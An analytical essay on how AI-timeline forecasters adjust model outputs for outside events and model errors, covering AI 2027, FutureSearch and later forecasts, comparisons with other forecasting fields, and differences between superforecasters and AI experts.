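Few forecasters have answered conditional questions about how war or regulation would change AI dates, so people who build timeline models usually account for such events by adjusting the model's output using their own judgment. These adjustments have shifted well-known forecasts by one or two years, usually without a calculation that others could check.

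### The final step in the AI 2027 forecast

When preparing *AI 2027*, Lifland trusted the benchmarks-and-gaps model most. It first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people work for up to eight hours. It then adds the time AI would need to get from those tests to real work at an AI company, such as handling very large codebases. Lifland, Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch each ran the model with their own estimates, then gave an all-things-considered forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive.

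| | Median from the model | All-things-considered median | All-things-considered 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Lifland and Jurkovic say that geopolitics and macroeconomics influenced the last step, but not how much time each one added. A computational physicist who wrote a long critique of the model's equations and code skipped the all-things-considered forecasts because the document gave no further information about them. The complaint is fair, because a reader who thought a recession more likely than Lifland did could rerun the model with different numbers but couldn't tell how much of his two-year adjustment already accounted for one.

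Subtracting the model's dates from the final ones doesn't isolate the effect of outside events either. Jurkovic's 90th percentile was 2044 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model but 2040 in the final forecast. Wars and recessions make very late arrival more likely, so something else must have made that date earlier. The cause was probably Jurkovic's other model, which extended the trend in AI's time horizon and had a 90th percentile of 2033.

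FutureSearch explained itself better. In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, Dan Schwarz gives three main reasons for the company's later date:

- governments might intervene more, or there might be a geopolitical crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan
- leading AI companies might stumble, for example if OpenAI lost a lawsuit over its for-profit business
- the companies might not give superhuman coders full priority

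Schwarz writes that these reasons moved the median by about a year. However, the unrounded medians in the same post are January 2032 and November 2033, which are 22 months apart. Schwarz doesn't divide the 22 months among the reasons, but a reader can estimate the total risk they imply. A lognormal curve through FutureSearch's 10th percentile and median from the model gives roughly a 57% chance of arrival by November 2033. To bring that down to 50%, outside events would have to push this share of those arrivals past that date:

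1 − 50% ÷ 57% ≈ 12%

This is a modest allowance for government action, war and company trouble combined. If the derailment risk in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast were constant from year to year, it would total 34% over the same eight and a half years, although their milestone was more demanding.

Most of FutureSearch's disagreement with Lifland and Jurkovic was technical. FutureSearch allowed 39 more months than they did for overcoming four obstacles, measured at AI's 2024 pace of progress. Fourteen of those months were for AI to learn to work without ready feedback, such as automatic code tests. A reader who saw only FutureSearch's final date of 2033 could easily mistake this disagreement for pessimism about politics.

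### Outside events and errors in the model

A forecaster may move a model's date because a war might interfere or because the model might be wrong. Published adjustments often don't separate these reasons. The 2025 document mentioned geopolitics and macroeconomics, but Lifland explained the same move to 2030 differently in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 history of the forecasts. He said he had put some weight on the model being confused, having a poor framework or missing factors, and on other methods that gave later dates. He did not name war or recession, though they might be among the missing factors.

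The model did have serious problems. In one version of the time-horizon trend, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings then takes a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

With those settings, AI could do tasks of any length by about the end of 2028, however short the tasks it could do at the start. When one reader changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

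The benchmarks-and-gaps model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the milestone. In the example Lifland and Jurkovic later gave, AI halfway to the milestone should have multiplied the speed of research by 1.9, but the code multiplied it by 3.1. The bug made the model's median about nine months too early.

When modellers fix errors in a model, the allowance for those errors should shrink, but the risk of war stays the same. Unknown errors can also make a model's date too early or too late, so they are a reason to widen the distribution on both sides, while interruptions mainly lengthen the late tail. A forecast that assumes no interruption still needs an allowance for errors, though not for war.

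Lifland's 2025 forecasts show why it matters how much of an adjustment is for errors in the model. In May he corrected several weaknesses in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, including its treatment of diminishing returns to research. This moved his median in the model from December 2028 to March 2030, closing most of the gap with his own forecast of 2030. If he had originally adjusted the model's date only for errors like these, he could have kept the 2030 forecast. Instead, in July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. This may have been reasonable, since finding several errors suggests that more remain, but nobody else can judge it without knowing how much of his original adjustment was for errors.

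### Adjustments from December 2025 to August 2026

When the group replaced its model in December 2025, Lifland again put the coding milestone later than the model did, this time by about a year and a half. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he defended this partly by citing his record. He had moved the old model's date from December 2028 to 2030 to account for unknown unknowns, "and I'm glad I did", because 2030 now looked more accurate. He repeated this argument in August 2026.

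The evidence that the old model's date was too early was another forecast by the same group. Its new model predicted superhuman coders in about 2032, but none yet existed to test the prediction against. The group's November forecast pointed the other way, predicting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In the group's models, AI automates coding before it automates research, so if the November forecast is right, even December 2028 was too late for the superhuman coder. Lifland was right that errors in the old model made its date too early, but the model also seems to have missed something that had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

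He has also adjusted towards earlier dates. In January 2026, his final date for AI that matches top human experts at almost all cognitive work was 1.5 years earlier than the model's. He reasoned that the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, both of which would speed up progress.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo moved all the model's dates one year later, partly out of caution. He also raised the chances of AGI arriving very early or very late, and gave a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050.

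The August 2026 forecasts from Lifland and colleagues assumed no outside slowdown, so their adjustments should have covered only the model's mistakes and technical omissions. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered the probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He had considered reasons for an earlier date, including early test results suggesting that AI was already as good as human experts at some judgments about research, and spending on data centres that looked likely to be higher than assumed in the model. He had also considered reasons for a later one, since problems with AI's reasoning and alignment might become the main obstacle to automating coding, and there could be other obstacles nobody had thought of.

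Halstead didn't derive the ten-point cuts from anything, but they can be written as a weighted average. They match an 80% weight on the model and a 20% weight on a more sceptical view, in which the Automated Coder has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035:

by 2030: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

by 2035: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

When the adjustment is written this way, readers can dispute either the sceptical view or its weight. They can also make a separate allowance for outside events. For example, a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that war or regulation would push arrival past 2035 can multiply 80% by 0.9 to get 72%. This would count war twice if Halstead's cut had already included it.

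### Evidence from other fields

Companies that forecast demand for their products often let managers adjust a computer's prediction by hand. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues tested the practice in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that managers were too optimistic about sales.

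A manager usually has a specific reason for a large change, such as a planned promotion, whereas a small one may be tinkering. By analogy, an AI forecaster should move a date a long way if a chip blockade has begun, but not because of vague unease. But the managers learned their actual sales within weeks or months, while AI forecasters may wait years to find out whether an adjustment helped, and then they get only one result.

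Economists adjust the output of large economic models with "add factors". If a model's predictions of consumer spending have been 0.5% too low for several quarters, the forecaster adds 0.5% to the next prediction. In *The role of judgment in macroeconomic forecasting accuracy* (1990), Stephen McNees compared adjusted American forecasts with the unadjusted output of the same models. The adjustments generally helped, but forecasters tended to make them too large.

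An AI forecaster can also use recent errors to set the size of an adjustment. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the measures they tracked had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence begins in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At those speeds it would begin later:

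21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

21 ÷ 0.75 = 28 months, or August 2027

In August, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder one month earlier than the model's to account for this method. The change is small, but it has a source. The method's weakness is that it assumes past errors will continue. By November, AI seemed to be ahead of the scenario in speeding up its own development, so a correction for slow progress would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

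Governments have fixed the size of some adjustments in advance. The British Treasury tells officials to add a percentage to early estimates of a project's cost and duration, because planners tend to be too optimistic. The consultancy Mott MacDonald derived the percentages in 2002 from 50 large public projects. For equipment and development projects, which include software, the upper figures are 54% for duration and 200% for capital cost. Officials can reduce them as they deal with particular risks.

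Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated similar uplifts for British transport projects in 2004, and gave the chance of overspending with each one. A rail planner who adds 40% to the budget still has a 50% chance of overspending, and adding 57% reduces the chance to 20%.

The AI adjustments of April 2025 were similar in size to the Treasury's figures for project duration. Lifland's lengthened the forecast time to superhuman coders by about 40%, and FutureSearch's by 27%. This similarity is not evidence that the adjustments were right, because the Treasury's figures come from finished projects, and there is no comparable record of when past transformative technologies were forecast to arrive and when they did.

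### Six tests of an adjustment

These fields suggest that a principled adjustment should have a named cause and a size based on, for example, past errors or a hazard rate. The forecaster should consider reasons to move the date in both directions, leave out anything the model already includes, and choose the adjustment or a rule for it before seeing the model's output. Someone should then score the adjustment once the outcome is known.

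| Test | FutureSearch, April 2025 | Lifland, April 2025 | Halstead, August 2026 | Kokotajlo, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named cause | Yes | Only in general terms | Partly | Yes |
| Derived size | Not published | Not published | No | Roughly |
| Both directions | Published only delays | Not published | Yes | Yes |
| No double counting | Unclear | Unclear | Partly checked | Some overlap |
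| Fixed in advance | No sign of it | No sign of it | No | No |
| Scored | Not yet | Only against later forecasts | Possible in 2030 | Not yet |

Double counting was a particular risk in April 2025. The benchmarks-and-gaps model already included time for "unknown unknowns" (5.5 months in Lifland's version and 14.7 in FutureSearch's) and allowed for slower growth in investment from 2029. A forecaster who moved the date later for unknown obstacles or a weak economy could be counting the same problems twice. Halstead was more careful, and noted that the trend in coding uplift should already reflect the delays that alignment problems had caused so far. Kokotajlo's adjustment was not an independent check on the model, because it used some of the same evidence about coding uplift.

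None of the four adjustments was clearly fixed in advance. Halstead cut the probabilities because the model's output felt too confident. A forecaster who works this way can keep adjusting the result until it matches what they already believed, in which case the model adds little. The same can happen when forecasters choose a model's settings. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices. They tried to choose the settings before looking at the results, although Lifland had seen a simpler model's results before choosing some of his.

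Halstead's adjustment to the later stages was closer to a rule. To allow for steps in AI research that the model might omit, Halstead set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI in a quarter of the simulations. Anyone can apply the same rule to a new version of the model, or change the quarter to a half and see how the results change.

Forecasters can score an adjustment if they publish the model's figure as well as their own. If the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030, Halstead's 60% will get a Brier score of 0.16 and the model's 70% will get a better 0.09. If it doesn't, Halstead will score 0.36 and the model 0.49. One result will be weak evidence about Halstead's judgment, but a record of many pairs could show whether AI forecasters' adjustments improve accuracy.

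Cotra's January 2026 forecast of time horizon included a judgmental adjustment. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress might be faster. METR's faster doubling time of 131 days would have implied about 40 hours, so Cotra in effect gave it roughly a quarter of the weight. By March the forecast looked much too low, so the adjustment was in the right direction but too small.

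Lifland made an adjustment in 2021 that has held up less well. His median for AGI was about 2060, partly because he thought people drawn to AI and AI safety were likely to favour short timelines. By April 2025 his median was 2031. The bias he suspected may have been real, but it was a poor reason to expect AGI so late.

### A guess or an implied zero

The best argument for making a rough adjustment is that leaving it out is also a guess. A forecaster who publishes a model's date as a prediction of what will happen, without allowing for outside events, implies that they have zero chance of causing a delay. Suppose the true chance that war or regulation pushes the milestone past a deadline is 15%. A guess of 5% or 25% is wrong by 10 points, but a guess of zero is wrong by 15. Any positive guess is closer to the truth than zero if it is less than twice the true figure. FutureSearch's implied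 12% therefore improved its forecast if the real risk was above 6%, which seems likely over a period of more than eight years in which a war over Taiwan was possible.

This defence is weaker for errors in the model, because unknown errors could make the date too early or too late. Lifland expects them mostly to make it too early, and the corrections of May 2025 support him, since five of the seven changes to the benchmarks-and-gaps model moved its median later. An incomplete list of obstacles also tends to make a task look quicker than it is. But the surprises of 2026 pointed to earlier dates, as AI sped up its own development more than the forecasters had expected. A forecaster who suspects an error but can't identify it has a better reason to widen the distribution than to move the median.

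The defence also doesn't justify hiding the guess in a single final date. If FutureSearch had published its 12% separately, a reader who thought the risk was 30% could have used that figure instead without rebuilding the model, and FutureSearch could have lowered its own estimate as the expected date approached.

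## Why superforecasters and AI experts have differed

Superforecasters earned their name by predicting wars, elections and economic events. In 2022 they expected advanced AI much later than specialists did. One hypothesis is that they gave more weight to politics, war and economic limits, while the specialists thought mainly about the technology. If so, the superforecasters' later dates partly reflect delays they expected from these outside factors, and anyone using a specialist's forecast might want to allow for similar delays.

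If the hypothesis is right, superforecasters should expect more interruptions than experts do. The two groups should also roughly agree about the next two or three years, when a major shock is unlikely. The evidence mostly goes against both predictions.

### The 2022 tournament

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The experts included specialists in nuclear war and biological risks, and only nine AI specialists gave a date for "advanced AI".

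That milestone was a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Participants also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
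| 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |

Teams summarized their members' reasons, some of which concerned outside events. One team noted that wars might halt progress but might also start an arms race. Others mentioned laws passed out of fear of AI, or a catastrophe that set humanity back by decades. Technical reasons for late dates were more common, such as the need for new breakthroughs, a shortage of training data and the difficulty of building one system that could do everything on the list. Because Hadshar combines the reasons from all teams, we can't tell whether superforecasters worried about outside events more than experts did.

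The forecasts themselves are more informative. For outside events alone to explain the gap in 2050, superforecasters would have to expect them to prevent this share of the arrivals that experts foresaw:

1 − 20.5% ÷ 45.5% ≈ 55%

Yet superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most of the tournament's questions, many of which were about disasters such as nuclear war and pandemics. People who think disasters are less likely would need to expect far more regulation or economic trouble to reach 55%.

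Expecting slower technical progress can also make outside events matter more, because they have more time to occur before the milestone. At a constant 4% a year, roughly the rate implied by several forecasts of an invasion of Taiwan, the chance of a war is 62% over the 24 years to 2046 and 79% over the 38 years to 2060. A superforecaster who expects the milestone later than an expert could therefore expect a higher chance of disruption before it, even if they agreed about the annual risk.

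The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. A difference between the groups on any single question may therefore partly reflect how it was worded.

### The tournament forecasts in Epoch AI's model

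Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also put some of the tournament's forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. They used these forecasts in place of Epoch AI's assumptions about spending and algorithms and left most other settings unchanged.

| | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
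| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

Spending growth made the most difference to the dates, followed closely by algorithmic progress. In the middle of each range, spending doubles about every 17 months in Epoch AI's forecast, every six years in the experts' and every eight years in the superforecasters'. The experts, like the superforecasters, therefore expected much slower spending growth than Epoch AI did. Epoch AI's date differs from the superforecasters' by 29 years and from the experts' by more than half that.

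Part of the difference in spending comes from the periods covered. Epoch AI's rate applies until spending nears a limit, while the tournament rates are averages from 2024 to 2050. If spending started at $60 million and reached Epoch AI's median limit of about $165 billion by 2050, the average would be:

(165,000 ÷ 60)^(1/26) − 1 ≈ 36% a year

That is still several times the superforecasters' rate. For slumps to explain the rest of the gap, spending would have to not grow at all in nearly three years out of four, bringing average growth down from 36% to 9%. Hardly anyone expects recessions that often, so the superforecasters must also have expected slow growth in ordinary years.

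Their written reasons fit this. One team gave an economic reason, that the days of "easy money" might be over, and pointed to cuts at Meta and Google. Other teams argued that the cost of the largest experiments had already levelled off, that cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the need to spend, or that a shortage of data would make bigger models pointless. One suggested that researchers had been "showing off" and that companies would come to their senses. These arguments are about whether spending more on AI is worthwhile, and someone could accept them while expecting peace and steady economic growth.

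Geopolitics was one of the reasons given for higher spending. One team thought a public project on the scale of the Manhattan Project was fairly likely at some point, and mentioned competition between the United States and China. In this part of the tournament, forecasters treated political events mainly as a reason to expect AI sooner.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave 3.75%. The direct question had a harder milestone, a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, and this explains the gap better than outside events do. Someone could expect developers to have enough compute by 2070 and still doubt that AI would transform the economy so quickly. To explain the whole gap, outside events would have to prevent 93% of arrivals. The experts' answers differed in the same way. The model gave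 65% with their inputs, and they gave 16% when asked directly.

Spending has since grown far faster than either group expected. If costs grew 11% a year, an experiment that cost $35 million in 2024 would cost about $530 million in 2050. Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in three months of 2026. Epoch AI's model has a median of 2029 with its newer settings.

### Short-run forecasts

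The possibility of a war or a new law is unlikely to explain a disagreement about the next three years, so the tournament's early results are a better test of the hypothesis. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions with known answers, including four on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved.

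| AI result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and AI experts clearly disagreed about the technology. For outside events alone to explain the gap between their averages, those events would have had to prevent, within three years, about 61% of the results that the experts foresaw. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who were unusually worried about derailment, reached a similar figure only over a twenty-year period.

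Superforecasters were also more cautious than experts about climate technology, and their caution made their forecasts more accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50. The real cost was $7.50. Their forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was about half the experts' forecast, and the true amount was far lower than either. Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. These results suggest that superforecasters generally expect technology to improve slowly, which helped their hydrogen forecasts but made their AI forecasts worse.

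The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar attitude in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 in the concerned group were experts. According to the institute's summary, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups still thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They differed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

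The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. This is the closest the study comes to the hypothesis, since a strong response could include slowing AI down. But the question was about the risk of catastrophe, and better safety work could reduce that risk without delaying AI. Three experts in the concerned group lowered their risk estimates because politicians and the public had started paying attention to the risk after GPT-4, so some experts, like superforecasters, took politics into account.

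### The gap in 2026

Since 2025, the institute has surveyed a larger panel, which began with 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports in its first results that experts and superforecasters largely agreed, although superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Some experts gave reasons one might associate with superforecasters. One wrote that radical change in major systems "just takes longer than 4-5 years", and another expected AI to run into thousands of bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy.

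By spring 2026, superforecasters were giving earlier dates than AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that used a demanding definition of AGI. The AI must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Participants estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the year this would happen if it did.

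| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |

The median years assume that AGI arrives this century, so they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. That 20% includes scenarios in which a permanent ban, a collapse of civilisation or an unsolved technical obstacle prevents AGI. The medians still account for temporary interruptions, such as a war that would delay AGI from 2045 to 2060.

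The experts' unconditional median is about 2057, given a 20% chance that AI never arrives and a 75% chance, if the condition is met, that it arrives by 2065. This figure is rough because it combines the group's median answers to separate questions. Both groups gave the condition an 80% chance of being met, so it can't be hiding a greater fear of lasting interruptions among superforecasters.

Superforecasters' timelines have shortened a lot since the tournament, when they gave 2060 for an easier milestone. The gap between them and the experts may also have changed partly because different experts took part. The tournament's experts included many specialists in existential risk, while the newer panel has leading AI scientists, economists and policy experts, who may always have expected slower progress. But superforecasters on the newer panel did change their minds. Between summer 2025 and spring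 2026, their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale used to compare major technologies, rose about twice as much as the experts'.

Superforecasters may still expect AI to affect the economy more slowly than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, superforecasters predicted that 10% of new hires in 2040 would be entry-level, while experts predicted 7.8%. This is a small difference on one question, and some participants attributed low hiring to the wider economy rather than to AI.

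In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Superforecasters were slightly more likely to expect an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage by 2050 (70%, compared with 62% for experts). Such an event could provoke stricter laws, so this difference gives the hypothesis a little support.

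A restriction on release might not delay the technology, because a company could keep using the model internally. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order came close to meeting the question's terms, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Todd's scoring

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

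Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, and it did so in April. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September.

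Experts made very large mistakes too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Todd explains his own errors mainly on technical grounds. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. If superforecasters did the same, they were making a judgment about trends and need not have assumed a war or recession. The revenue forecast is the most likely of these to have reflected economic caution, because a recession could have reduced sales. Yet forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026 were right.

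These results are less independent than they look, because faster progress in AI raised both the benchmark scores and the revenue. They are good evidence that superforecasters misjudged the technology, but provide very little evidence about whether they overestimated rare shocks. Seven years without a shock can rule out only very high risks, and 18 months can rule out even less. A forecaster who initially thought a 1% annual risk of war over Taiwan was as likely to be right as a 4% risk should, after 18 months without a war, give the 1% figure about a 51% chance.

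Accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks also don't guarantee good judgment about war. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-run accuracy with their views on long-term risks, it found almost no correlation. Superforecasters' skill is best established on short-range geopolitical and economic questions. It would be reasonable to rely more on AI specialists for how fast the technology will improve, and more on superforecasters for the chance of a war in the next few years. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting how long such a war would delay AI.
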